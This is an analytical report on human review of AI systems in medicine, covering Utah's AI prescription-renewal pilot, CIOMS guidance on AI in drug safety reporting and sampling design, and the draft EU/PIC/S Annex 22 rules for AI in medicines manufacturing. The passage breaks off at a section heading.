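Suppose a woman in Utah has no refills left for her blood pressure tablets. She opens Doctronic's website and confirms her identity and location. Before discussing the prescription, the software must tell her that she is dealing with AI, how the company will use her data and where she can complain to the state. She pays $4. According to Medical Economics (2026), this covers the identity check and the retrieval of her records.

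The software looks up the patient in a national pharmacy database to confirm that she has a valid prescription. The database connects to about 95% of pharmacies, according to Healthesystems. The software then asks about side effects and changes in her health, and checks for drug interactions and other reasons not to renew. If it finds no problem, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new medicine or change a dose.

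The pilot covers about 190 medicines for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. According to the state's memorandum, the pilot also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but this is doubtful. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) points out that the list includes levothyroxine, for thyroid disease, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, both of which need blood tests for safe use.

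If the woman reports a worrying symptom or the software is uncertain, the software sends the request to a physician, who can see her by video at no charge. Otherwise, the renewal goes to her pharmacy after any required approval. Drug Topics (2026) reports that the pharmacist must be able to see that an automated system produced the renewal.

### The planned stages

The plan has three phases, which correspond to different review models:

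| Phase | What physicians check | Review model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | HITL |
| 2 | Renewals that have already gone to the pharmacy | Asynchronous HOTL |
| 3 | A random sample of renewals | Asynchronous HOTL with sample review |

Escalated requests still need a clinician in every phase, so phases 2 and 3 are hybrids overall.

Accounts differ on how long phase 1 lasts. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says that physicians review the output for the first 250 patients, while Drug Topics counts the first 250 requests. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, Medical Economics and Nonalgorithmic say 250 for each class or group of medicines. The main text of the agreement gives no number and refers to part 3C of the company's proposal, an attached schedule, for the three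 phases, so the figures here come from secondary accounts.

The limit of 250 requests most likely applies to each class separately. This reading has the most support and better fits the pilot's progress. Patients had made 2,317 requests by the end of September 2026, yet the latest reports still place the pilot in phase 1. Under a single limit of 250, the pilot would have left phase 1 long before then, unless the state had held it back for another reason.

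The difference matters for safety because 250 reviews spread over 190 medicines would average little more than one each. Physicians might see dozens of renewals for common blood pressure tablets and none for a blood thinner. Counting by class avoids this, although a rarely used drug could still get few reviews within its class. It also means that one class could be under HITL while another is under HOTL.

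Accounts of phase 2 also conflict. Nonalgorithmic reports that physicians review each of the next 1,000 requests after release, whereas Fierce Healthcare reports that the company checks a 10% sample, which would leave about 900 of those renewals unreviewed.

It is also unclear how far the results determine when a phase ends. According to Becker, the AI can handle a class by itself once physicians have completed the 250 reviews. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that the authorities can allow more autonomy only if earlier results justify it. A review count alone is a weak condition, because the AI could do badly in the 250 reviews and still meet it.

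### What the reported results show

In May, the state published data from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports how often physicians agreed with each kind of decision, which works out as follows for every 100 cases:

| AI's decision | Reviewing physician's opinion | Cases per 100 |
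|---|---|---|
| Renew | Renewal was appropriate | 66 |
| Renew | More information needed, such as a laboratory result | 6 |
| Escalate | Escalation was appropriate | 19 |
| Escalate | Escalation was overly cautious | 9 |

The physicians therefore agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the escalations.

Other accounts give a figure of 97% for the renewals, which is the share of cases in which at least one of two physicians approved. The second physician reviewed a case when the first wanted more information, and usually thought the renewal could go ahead.

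Both figures are correct, but 91% is the better measure of agreement with a single reviewer. The second physician reviewed only the renewals the first had not approved, so this step could only raise the figure. If second physicians had also checked the approved renewals, they might have objected to some.

Nonalgorithmic summarises later, less favourable data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the public radio station KUER published on 22 October. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests from January to September, or about a quarter at most. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns.

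This may be consistent with the 72%, because the two figures cover different periods and the larger total may include requests that never reached a decision, for example because the patient gave up or asked for a medicine that was not on the list. But the AI has completed far fewer renewals than the number of requests suggests, and only completed renewals can show whether its approvals are safe.

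The pilot still appears to be in phase 1. In July, Perrone (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. But in August Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that doctors were still in the loop, and in October Origo reported that a physician had to approve every recommendation.

### What a run of clean reviews can prove

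If physicians review 250 renewals and find no harmful errors, the true error rate could still be above zero, because a system that makes occasional errors may make none in 250 cases.

If no harmful errors are seen in *n* renewals, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. This assumes that each renewal has the same probability *p* of a harmful error, independent of the others. The chance of seeing no errors is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

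| Reviews with no harmful error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors in 10,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, but 250 clean reviews cannot rule out one harmful error in every 100 renewals, which would be a serious problem in a service used by thousands of people. The conflicting accounts of phase 2 matter because reviewing all of the next 1,000 renewals could bring the bound down to 0.3%, while a clean 10% sample of them would support a bound no lower than 3%.

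The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every harmful error. If Utah's reviewers caught only about a third of them, as physicians did in the CORA experiment, 250 reviews without a detected error would be compatible with a true error rate of about 3.5%.

Repeat patients also weaken the evidence. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine. If the system has no record of a patient's kidney disease, it may make the same mistake with each of that patient's medicines. Three renewals for one patient therefore provide less information than one renewal for each of three patients.

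The reviews also apply only to the system that physicians reviewed. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians judged some escalations overly cautious. This could spare patients unnecessary waits for a physician. But the AI would then approve kinds of cases it used to escalate, and the earlier approvals provide little evidence about those. The state has said it is in no hurry to reduce the system's excess caution.

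Doctronic reports no adverse events. With fewer than 600 completed renewals, the lowest possible upper bound on the adverse event rate is about 0.5%, assuming the company would have heard about every patient who came to harm. The 3/*n* rule works only when the count is zero, so it does not apply to the 13 safety concerns. If all 13 came from renewals that the AI completed, the rate of safety concerns was at least 2.2%. A safety concern is not the same as an injury, and a physician may have stopped the renewal in time, but phase 2 would remove that protection.

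### Why agreement is not accuracy

A physician and an AI system are especially likely to agree on a harmful renewal if both lack the same information. In the five-month data, physicians used the information the AI had gathered, mainly the pharmacy record and the patient's answers, to judge whether a renewal was appropriate.

The state's memorandum explains that such a record shows which medicines the patient collected but may leave out recent blood tests, blood pressure readings or a hospital doctor's decision to stop a drug. Jaiswal and colleagues wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, in a passage quoted by Nonalgorithmic, that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." If the woman's kidneys have begun to fail and she does not know it, the AI could recommend renewing her tablets and the physician could approve them, and the data would count this as agreement.

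Disagreement is also hard to interpret. When one physician asks for a blood test and another approves the renewal without it, the first may be too cautious or the second too relaxed. To find out who was right, the state would need to know what happened to the patient.

Doctronic's own physicians carried out the reviews, so the reviewers were not independent either. The company benefits from less review because it can then handle more renewals with fewer doctors. This does not show that the physicians were biased, but results from reviewers with no connection to the company would be more convincing. The physicians also assessed the AI's recommendation instead of first deciding for themselves, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

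A stronger test would give outside clinicians more complete records, hide the AI's decision from them and follow the patients afterwards. The state has started an independent review, but Nonalgorithmic reports that it relies on 10 volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor. The volunteers would remove the conflict of interest, but they would still lack information if they worked from the same limited records.

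#### Should the AI need a full medical record?

The state considered requiring Doctronic to obtain a patient's medical record or arrange a telehealth visit before renewing a prescription. In its memorandum of 6 May, it recommended a weaker rule, under which Doctronic would have to suggest both options but a patient could decline them and give a reason.

The state argued that other services also renew prescriptions with little information. In an emergency, Utah pharmacists can already supply some medicines without the prescriber's approval, for up to 30 days or in the quantity last dispensed. In busy clinics, a doctor who does not know the patient may approve renewals from a queue after only a brief look at the record. A strict rule could also exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah's adults by one estimate and may need the service most.

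These comparisons do not fully justify the weaker rule. The memorandum acknowledges that pharmacists and emergency doctors have information that the AI lacks, such as findings from an in-person conversation or physical examination. It also accepts that medical history matters most for long-term conditions, which are what Doctronic treats. One of its reasons for the weaker rule is that physicians review every renewal in phase 1, but this will no longer be true in phase 2.

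The state did propose stricter rules for some medicines, including removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. Before renewing certain blood thinners, the software would have to ask about bleeding, recent procedures and other medicines, and send the patient to a physician after any "yes". Patients on these drugs would also need current laboratory results and regular visits to a physician. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, Doctronic would need a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill.

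### The licensing board's call for suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately. In a letter listing 11 members, the board wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and interactions and assess whether the medicine still works. Without this check, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

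KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the state refused mainly on the grounds that a licensed physician reviewed every refill decision, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". The state also said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and suggested many changes. The Department of Commerce added that the law did not require it to consult the board.

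The state's main reply is reasonable for phase 1 if the reviews are careful, but it does not address the board's concern about what happens once physicians stop approving renewals in advance, or the complaint about who was in charge. Perrone reports that the five-member board overseeing the pilot was made up of AI specialists, none of them doctors.

Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford University, raised different objections in *JAMA Health Forum* in March. According to Stanford Law School's summary, she welcomed the initial physician review and the escalation rules but found little evidence of how well the system performed before launch. The company's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent care cases, in which it reported that the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether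 an existing prescription is still suitable, so the study provides little evidence about renewals.

Mello also criticised the lack of plans for an independent evaluation or to publish the company's findings. She warned that patients could lose a reason to see a doctor, since physicians often use an expiring prescription to bring them in and check on other problems. Another concern was that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system.

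In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello describes most of the medicines as low risk but warns of "scope creep", in which approval for one use of AI soon leads to much wider use. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable diabetes drugs once it has shown that the system is safe.

The state has since acted on several of these criticisms. It published the five-month data, began the independent review, proposed that Doctronic remove its malpractice disclaimer and set up a working group with the licensing board. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state also dropped two drugs from the list. In October, the state signed agreements with two large health systems to test AI tools. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the wider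 programme will include third-party evaluators.

### How Utah has staged its newer pilots

Utah approved a second refill service, August AI, in October 2026. Like the first, it checks requests against the pharmacy database and renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that prescribers will review refills before release at first and after release in later phases. HealthDay reports that the company needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight, so completing a set number of reviews will not be enough.

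Another pilot, from Nolla Health, goes further than renewals because the AI chooses a new treatment. Adults with mild or moderate acne photograph their faces, and the software can prescribe one of eight creams, gels or other skin medicines. A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are released. For the next 400 patients, the AI sends the prescriptions and a physician reviews them afterwards, every week. After that, a physician reviews at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

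If physicians found no harmful errors in the first 100 patients, the upper bound would be 3%, more than twice the bound for 250 reviews. If they found none in all 500, it would fall to 0.6%. Starting automatic release on weaker evidence is easier to defend here because the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, whereas a wrongly renewed blood thinner could cause serious bleeding. Nolla also met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

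## Drug safety reports: from checking every case to checking samples

Utah plans to move from full review to samples within a single pilot. Drug safety departments face the same choice over the reports they receive from patients, doctors and others who suspect a medicine has caused harm. Some have used AI for years. One company has used it to translate reports since 2021, and people still check every translation.

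### How a report becomes a case

Suppose a man in Lisbon phones a drug manufacturer because his mother fainted and spent a night in hospital after starting a new tablet. The company's staff write down what he says, translate it into English and enter it in a safety database. They code "fainted" with a term from MedDRA, a standard medical dictionary, so that analysts can count it with similar reports. They also look for duplicates, since the mother's doctor may have reported the same event.

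Someone then has to judge the case. The hospital stay makes it serious. To assess causality, a medical reviewer considers when she took the tablet, whether her other medicines or illnesses could explain the fainting, and whether the product label already lists fainting. These judgements help determine whether the company must send the report to regulators by an expedited deadline. If software wrongly files the case as non-serious, the report may get less attention and go out late.

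Once the report is in a database, analysts use it to look for signals, which are signs that a medicine may be causing a harm nobody had linked to it. They usually start with drugs and events that appear together more often than expected, then examine the individual reports.

AI already does some of this work. CIOMS lists systems that code medicines and find duplicate reports in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database. It also lists systems that sort incoming reports at the Swedish Medical Products Agency and search the scientific literature for Lareb, the Dutch drug safety centre. Much of the other research is still experimental. Drug companies may rely mostly on vendors' software, which has no public description, so published results cover only part of what is in use.

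### What CIOMS recommends

The most detailed advice on how much of this work people should check comes from a report that CIOMS's *Working Group XIV* published on 4 December 2025. A public consultation on the draft drew more than 1,000 comments from 46 organisations, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) presentation *CIOMS Working Group XIV Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance* (Durand, 2025). Durand describes the report as a broad framework, not a detailed technical guide. Companies therefore have to choose their own error limits and sample sizes.

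CIOMS recommends oversight in proportion to risk. A company should consider how likely an error is, how easily someone would notice it, how much harm it could do, and how far the process relies on the AI's output without other evidence. Some human oversight is the norm, and a company that wants to run a process with nobody in or on the loop should justify this with a risk assessment and take measures to reduce the risk. It should also document its test results, its performance limits, the conditions for adding or removing checks, and how the work will continue if the AI fails.

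At launch, people may need to review a large share of the outputs. As confidence grows, the company can have them review less often, review fewer outputs or review each one less thoroughly. These reductions should depend on indicators chosen beforehand and on experts' examination of sample outputs. This is a stronger condition than the 250-review count reported for Utah.

The company also has to be ready to restore the checks. CIOMS gives the example of software that detects serious cases but begins to miss some. People could then review every case the software marks non-serious until the company understands and fixes the problem. All the missed serious cases are in that group, so reviewers do not need to recheck the cases marked serious. The company should also recheck cases it processed before it noticed the problem, since some may already be overdue for reporting to the regulator.

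If errors persist, the company can retrain the model or stop using it, but either way it needs people to do the work in the meantime. CIOMS warns that automation may reduce the size and experience of the drug safety workforce. A company that has kept only enough reviewers to check a 5% sample may then be unable to review the other 95%.

The staged reduction that CIOMS describes is expert advice, not an EMA rule. In its 2024 reflection paper, which CIOMS summarises, the EMA accepts that drug safety may allow a more flexible approach to AI than other work on medicines, for example in scoring the severity of reports. However, the company that holds the marketing authorisation must validate and monitor the AI and document its performance. When CIOMS published its report, the EMA was planning further guidance on AI that would include drug safety.

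### What people check in five AI projects

CIOMS describes several projects that began before its report, so they are examples of current practice and not tests of its recommendations. Five of them show how much the level of review varies:

| Task | Stage | Main result | What people check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data from documents | Proof of concept | 39% less processing time | Every output |
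| Translating reports | In use since 2021 | About 30% less work in the first language | Every output |
| Finding duplicates | In use | Better than the regulator's earlier methods | Only groups that come up in analysts' work |
| Assessing causality | Research | 90% of related pairs found | No review plan for routine use |
| Writing database queries | Proof of concept | 78.3% of queries passed | Test outputs, against a reference standard |

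#### Extracting data

In the first project, a drug company used GPT-4 to fill in database fields from source documents. Four experienced employees processed cases either by hand or with the fields already filled in. The AI saved an estimated 39% of the time, or about 20 minutes per case, which implies a case took about 51 minutes without AI and 31 minutes with it.

The AI extracted an average of 69.4 data points per case, and staff corrected 2.4 of them, or about 3.5%. If the corrections were spread randomly across cases, only about one case in eleven would have needed none, so without review most cases would have entered the database with at least one error. Many of these errors might not have mattered.

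Corrections also measure only the errors that staff noticed. Scores for how well the AI's output matched the expected values ranged from 85% to 100% for clinical study cases and from 60% to 100% for cases from patient support programmes. A score of 60% is hard to reconcile with a correction rate of 3.5%. The low scores may come from a few fields or from harmless differences in wording, but staff may also have accepted wrong values because they were already on the screen. To find out, the company could ask other employees to extract the same data without seeing the AI's version.

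#### Translating reports

In the translation project, a drug company and its vendor started with Portuguese and later added Chinese, Dutch, French, German and Spanish. A human translator checks every translation, and the corrections help train later versions. Fewer than 10% of outputs now need correction. The team is considering checking only samples, with sample sizes that depend on the language.

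The team measures quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a machine translation resembles high-quality reference translations. The AI reached 0.6 within six months, which the team considered equal to a human translator. But BLEU is a poor basis for reducing review because it only measures similarity in wording. If the AI drops "not" from "the patient did not recover", the sentence still closely resembles the reference but has the opposite meaning. The share of translations with a medically important error would be a better measure.

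Sampling would also slow the AI's improvement. Translators now produce a training example whenever they correct a translation. If they read only one in twenty translations, they would produce about a twentieth as many examples.

#### Finding duplicates

The duplicate-detection project belongs to a regulator, evidently the FDA, that receives about 8,000 new reports a day. The software first discards pairs of reports that have too little in common, for example because the patients' details differ. It scores the similarity of each remaining pair and groups reports whose scores are above a threshold. It then picks the most representative report in each group and marks the others as duplicates. By July 2025, it had screened more than 30 million older reports.

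People cannot confirm this many results. Analysts see a group of duplicates only when they study a series of cases, and they can then change which report represents the group. The regulator also plans to leave duplicates out of the statistics it uses to look for signals. Those exclusions would take effect without anyone's approval, so this part would be human-on-the-loop (HOTL) review at most. CIOMS notes that the regulator did not yet have a solid quality assurance plan but planned periodic audits.

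The software's performance has depended heavily on the type of report. In an early study, the algorithm found 77% of known duplicate pairs among vaccine reports but only 13% among reports on biological medicines. Of the pairs it flagged in the two groups, 95% and 100% were real duplicates. After refinement, its F-measure was above 0.9 in some tests. This score combines the share of duplicates found with the share of flagged pairs that are real duplicates. The regulator has not yet studied how removing the duplicates affects its search for signals.

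#### Assessing causality

In the causality project, researchers trained a model on 50,000 cases to predict whether medical experts would judge that a medicine had caused an event. They based its structure on a decision tree they had developed with drug safety physicians. In tests on another 20,000 cases, the model found 90% of the drug-event pairs that experts had judged to be related. Of the pairs it classed as related, experts had judged 77.8% to be related.

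The model therefore missed one related pair in ten, and more than one in five of its positive results were false alarms. However, experts often disagree about causality, so some of these errors may be reasonable judgements. The researchers limited the model to solicited reports on medicines already on the market, which they considered lower risk. They did not describe how people would check the model in routine use, but CIOMS infers that a drug safety expert would still make the final decision.

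Checking a causality assessment, like checking a written diagnosis, takes much the same reasoning as making one. The same number of staff can therefore check far fewer causality assessments than extracted dates or names.

#### Writing database queries

Safety scientists often depend on technical staff to search a database for them. In the fifth project, GPT-4 turned questions in ordinary language into database queries. The share of queries that passed rose from 8.3% when the model had only the database structure to 78.3% when it also had a document explaining the business context.

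More than a fifth still did not pass. The tool is meant for people who cannot write such queries themselves, so they may have no way of noticing when a query runs but leaves out some relevant cases. Requiring them to approve each result would meet the definition of human-in-the-loop (HITL) review but would catch few of these errors.

### Why a missed duplicate differs from a missed signal

CIOMS uses duplicate reports and safety signals to show why the error rate alone cannot determine the level of review. Nobody expects software to find every duplicate in a very large database, and missing one has little or no effect on patient safety. For example, if 200 reports link a drug to headaches and one is a duplicate, the true count is 199.

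Duplicates matter more when there are few reports. A single duplicate can turn three reports of a rare liver injury into four and make the link to a drug look stronger than it is. Mistaking reports about two different patients for duplicates is worse, because it removes a real case, which could be a third of the evidence. An organisation can therefore flag more possible duplicates if a person will check them, but should be more cautious if the software removes them automatically.

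A missed signal can affect everyone who takes the medicine. CIOMS says that detecting a very serious signal late, during mass use, is very rare but potentially dramatic for public health. Automation can contribute to missed or delayed signals. In a study of the migraine medicine galcanezumab, software looked for other medicines in the same reports that could explain the harm. This let the researchers dismiss about 13% to 20% of the statistical signals, depending on the comparison drug. Medical experts checked the results because a wrong dismissal could end an investigation too early.

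A small number of errors can also hide a signal if they follow a pattern. If tired employees occasionally miscode liver failure, most reports of it still reach the analysts, but software that always miscodes a particular Portuguese phrase for it could remove every report using that phrase from the count. Both could have the same overall error rate, so reviewers need to look for repeated errors as well as count them.

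### How to design a sample

Suppose software marks 8,000 reports as non-serious in one month, and 40 of them are in fact serious. The company has enough staff to reread 400. If it chooses the 400 at random, it can expect to find two of the missed cases, and it has a 13% chance of finding none. Even if it finds none, it can only conclude from the 3/*n* rule that the error rate is probably below 0.75%, which could still mean up to 60 missed cases.

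They can find more errors by looking where errors are likely. Suppose 800 of the reports stand out, perhaps because the software was uncertain or the text mentions a hospital, and these contain 30 of the 40 missed cases. The staff could read 300 of these reports and 100 of the others:

| Group | Reports | Missed serious cases | Reports read | Missed cases that staff can expect to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
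| Stand out | 800 | 30 | 300 | 11.25 |
| Others | 7,200 | 10 | 100 | 0.14 |

Reviewers now find about 11 missed cases instead of two by reading the same number of reports. But the company cannot treat 11 errors in 400 reports, or almost 3%, as the overall error rate, because the true rate is 0.5%. It has to estimate the errors in each group separately and then add them up.

With targeting, the company learns less about the other 7,200 reports. If the 100 it reads from that group contain no errors, the true error rate there could still be as high as 3%, or 216 missed cases. A company that wants both to find errors and to estimate how many remain needs a larger random sample, which it could build up over several months.

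Targeted review also depends on the reliability of the measure used to select cases. CIOMS suggests that an AI system could pass cases that are difficult for it to a specialist, but cautions that organisations must validate confidence scores too. If the software gives a wrong answer a high confidence score, only the random sample is likely to reveal the mistake.

#### Rare cases

Rare cases cause a similar problem in tests before launch. A random test set may contain too few of them, so developers often add more. CIOMS warns that this can make the software look better than it will be in use.

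Suppose software detects 90% of the reports that involve pregnancy and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If half of the test reports involve pregnancy, about 95% of the flagged reports will be correct. If 1% of the reports in the real database involve pregnancy, only about 15% of the flagged reports will be correct, and staff will spend most of their time on false alarms.

The way developers find the extra cases can also skew the test. If they search for the word "pregnant", the test set may leave out a report that mentions only a scan at 12 weeks. The software could then appear to find nearly every relevant report because the test contains only the easy ones.

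#### Changed cases

When the AI changes, CIOMS recommends prioritizing samples related to the change. For example, if a company extends a system from medicines to vaccines, reviewers should read more vaccine reports. The company can also keep a set of inputs with known correct outputs and test the system on them after every update. Bryant (2026), a manager at the software company ArisGlobal, argues that trust in an AI system has to be re-established with each new model version, update and year of use.

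An overall sample can miss a small group even when nothing has changed. If 200 of 10,000 translations are from Dutch, a 1% random sample will include only about two of them. The translation team's plan to set sample sizes by language would avoid this.

Generative models can give different outputs for the same input, so a correct extraction in a sample does not guarantee that the model would extract the same document correctly again. CIOMS therefore suggests measuring how much the output changes over repeated runs. A company could run the same 100 documents through the model several times and check whether important fields, such as the outcome or the suspected medicine, stay the same.

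### A second model as the checker

A company could also use a second AI model to check the first. CIOMS calls this "AI-assisted human oversight" and suggests running an independent model in parallel, either once or continuously. The second model can process every case, which a small team cannot, and people can then examine the cases where the two models' results differ.

The benefit of a second model depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. Suppose the first misses 2% of serious cases, or 200 out of 10,000, and the second misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, the second would miss 20 of those 200. But the same vague wording may confuse both. If the second model misses half of the 200, 100 serious cases will get through with both models in agreement.

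It is hard to establish that two models are independent, because they may have learned from similar text, and a company may have trained both on the same past decisions. CIOMS also warns of a vicious circle in which AI-generated information becomes part of the reference standard for a later model. If nobody records which entries came from AI, the later model can learn an uncorrected mistake as correct.

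Language models can also rate the quality of another system's text. CIOMS notes that this works well at large scale but requires a strong evaluator, ideally a different model from the one under test, and usually needs calibration against human judgement. People should also read a random sample of the cases on which the models agree, because they would miss mistakes both models make if they reviewed only the disagreements.

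### Does checking everything cancel the benefit?

The commercial argument for sampling is that AI saves little if a person has to check all its output. Companies have limited staff to handle sudden surges in reports, and CIOMS agrees that experts should ideally not do work that a machine can do well.

However, the two projects that measured savings found them even with people checking every output. Data extraction saved an estimated 39% of processing time, and translation saved about 30% of the work. Sampling could save much more. If staff spent 31 minutes on one case in ten and none on the others, the average for data extraction would fall to about three minutes per case. But most of the cases that nobody read would probably contain an error.

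The main reply is that an average saving is poor evidence about the rare failure that delays a safety warning. When CIOMS set up the working group, it warned that automation focused only on efficiency and financial targets could remove the value that people add. In its view, the particular strength of drug safety reporting is that it collects the information needed to judge whether a drug caused the reaction in an individual case. A system that processes most reports correctly could still lose the unusual detail that makes a doctor suspect a new side effect.

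This is a good reason to keep people involved, but not proof that they should check everything. Reviewers also miss rare errors, especially after hundreds of correct outputs. The best use of their time may be to check the most important parts of every case and a sample of the rest. For example, a reviewer could always compare the suspected medicine, the event and the signs of seriousness with the original report, but check the reporter's profession in only one case in twenty.

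## Medicines manufacturing: which quality decisions need a person

Manufacturers make medicines in batches and must release each batch before sale, so they can stop a faulty medicine before anyone takes it, whereas drug safety departments deal with harm afterwards. A person decides whether to release each batch, so batch release stays under human-in-the-loop (HITL) review however much of the earlier work a company automates.

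### Who releases a batch

In the United States, a company's quality unit decides whether a batch can go on sale. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), an FDA warning letter to a Michigan manufacturer, mentions several of the unit's duties. The unit must make sure that the company has and follows written procedures, that someone reviews the batch records before release, and that production has adequate controls.

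In the EU, a named professional, the Qualified Person (QP), must certify each batch before the company can sell it. Annex 16 of the EU's GMP guidelines, "Certification by a Qualified Person and Batch Release" (as listed by GMP Publishing), covers this step. For veterinary medicines, Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers* reports that EU regulations in force since July 2026 include QP certification among their core requirements.

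A batch cannot leave the warehouse until a QP certifies it, even if the QP is ill and nobody else qualified can step in. To certify a batch of 100,000 vials, the QP relies on records of the filling, laboratory tests, inspection and any problems, rather than repeating the factory's work. If a camera system has accepted a cracked vial, the records will show that it passed. A physician assessing a drug safety report has the same problem if software has already dropped a symptom from it.

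Because each batch must wait for QP certification, staff also have time to catch the software's mistakes. If software wrongly accepts a vial, they can still find and remove it before the QP certifies the batch. In a clinic, a patient may rely on a normal scan result within minutes of software releasing it. Human-on-the-loop (HOTL) review is therefore easier to justify for the earlier steps in a factory than for results in a clinic, as long as staff do the later checks before certification.

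### What the draft Annex 22 permits

The European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of medicines inspectorates, published a draft annex on AI in July 2025. Inspectors working with the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with PIC/S, and the FDA and the UK's medicines regulator took part as observers (Drapeau, 2026, *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*). The new annex would supplement Annex 11, which covers computerised systems in general.

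PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* applies to models trained on data and used in critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The models must be static, so they do not learn during use, and deterministic, so identical inputs always give identical outputs. An image classifier with fixed settings can meet both conditions. The draft excludes generative AI and large language models from critical uses.

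What a person has to do depends on the model and the use:

| Model and use | Position in the draft | Must a person act on each output? |
|---|---|---|
| Static and deterministic, critical use, fully tested | Permitted | No |
| Static and deterministic, critical use, less tested because an operator makes the decision | Permitted | Yes, and the company monitors the operator |
| Adaptive, probabilistic or generative, critical use | Excluded | Human review does not lift the exclusion |
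| Generative, non-critical use | Permitted | Yes |

A well-tested classifier could therefore reject vials without anyone's approval, while a language model's summary of a training course would need a qualified person to take responsibility for it. The higher-stakes decision can get less review because the drafters also considered what a company can prove about a model in advance. A company can test a fixed classifier thoroughly and expect it to behave the same way tomorrow, whereas a language model may answer the same question differently.

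The draft does not explicitly settle whether a language model can have a *direct* impact on quality when a person makes the final decision. But it has rules for models that only advise an operator, which suggests that a use can be critical even when a person decides. This makes it hard for a company to argue that its model has no direct impact because a person has the final say.

The draft uses "human-in-the-loop" without defining it in the glossary. For non-critical generative AI, the draft makes qualified staff responsible for ensuring that outputs are suitable. A company could read that as permission to check some outputs after use, which would be human-on-the-loop review in causal terms. The final version would be clearer if it required staff to approve outputs before use.

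### Testing a model against the process it replaces

Before a company can use a model, a specialist in the process has to describe the model's intended use, including rare variations in the input, and set the acceptance criteria. Under a clause headed "No decrease", these criteria cannot be lower than what the existing process achieves.

Suppose a company's inspectors find 80% of cracked vials. A model that finds 17 of 20 cracked vials in a test scores 85%, but with so few vials its true rate could plausibly be from 64% to 95%. If it finds 340 of 400, the range narrows to between 81% and 88%, and the company can reasonably claim that the model is no worse than the inspectors. PIC/S also requires enough test data for adequate statistical confidence in each subgroup, such as each defect type or factory, so a company may need hundreds of examples of a rare defect.

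The comparison also requires measuring how well the inspectors perform. According to Drapeau, most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they want to automate. This clause could improve quality control even where a company decides against AI, because the company would learn how much its existing checks miss. However, a model may find more cracked vials than people do but also reject more good ones, and the draft does not explain how to weigh these against each other.

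Several rules protect the test. The developers must not have used the test data to build the model, and staff who have seen the data should not train the model unless they work in a pair with a colleague who has not. Experts, laboratory tests or validated equipment must confirm the correct answers. The company should record which features led to each classification, for example with a heat map, and a reviewer should examine them before approving the results. A heat map might reveal that a model recognises defective vials by a scratch on the test tray, in which case it could score perfectly in the test and then fail on the production line.

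### "Undecided" results and records of human review

The draft requires a threshold so that a model classifies only when suitable. If the model's confidence is very low, the company should consider having it return "undecided" instead of a guess. The draft does not specify what happens next. Sending these cases to a person would be escalation and would make the process a hybrid, but it would not catch errors the model makes with high confidence.

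Two clauses allow a company to test a model less if an operator makes the decision. The company must then include the operator's responsibility in the description of the intended use, monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process", and keep records of the review. If a critical process uses a lightly tested model, someone may have to review or test every output.

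Relying on an operator in place of some tests is safe only if the operator catches the errors those tests would have found. Experiments on physicians give little reason to assume this. Consistency is a weak measure of the operator's performance, since an operator who approves everything is consistent. Planting known errors in the queue would be a better test.

Once the model is in use, the company has to evaluate any change to the model, the system or the process, and justify any decision not to retest. It must also monitor performance and check whether the inputs still resemble the ones it planned for. For example, a camera system can perform worse because a lamp above the conveyor belt has dimmed, even if the software hasn't changed.

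### The consultation and the workshop

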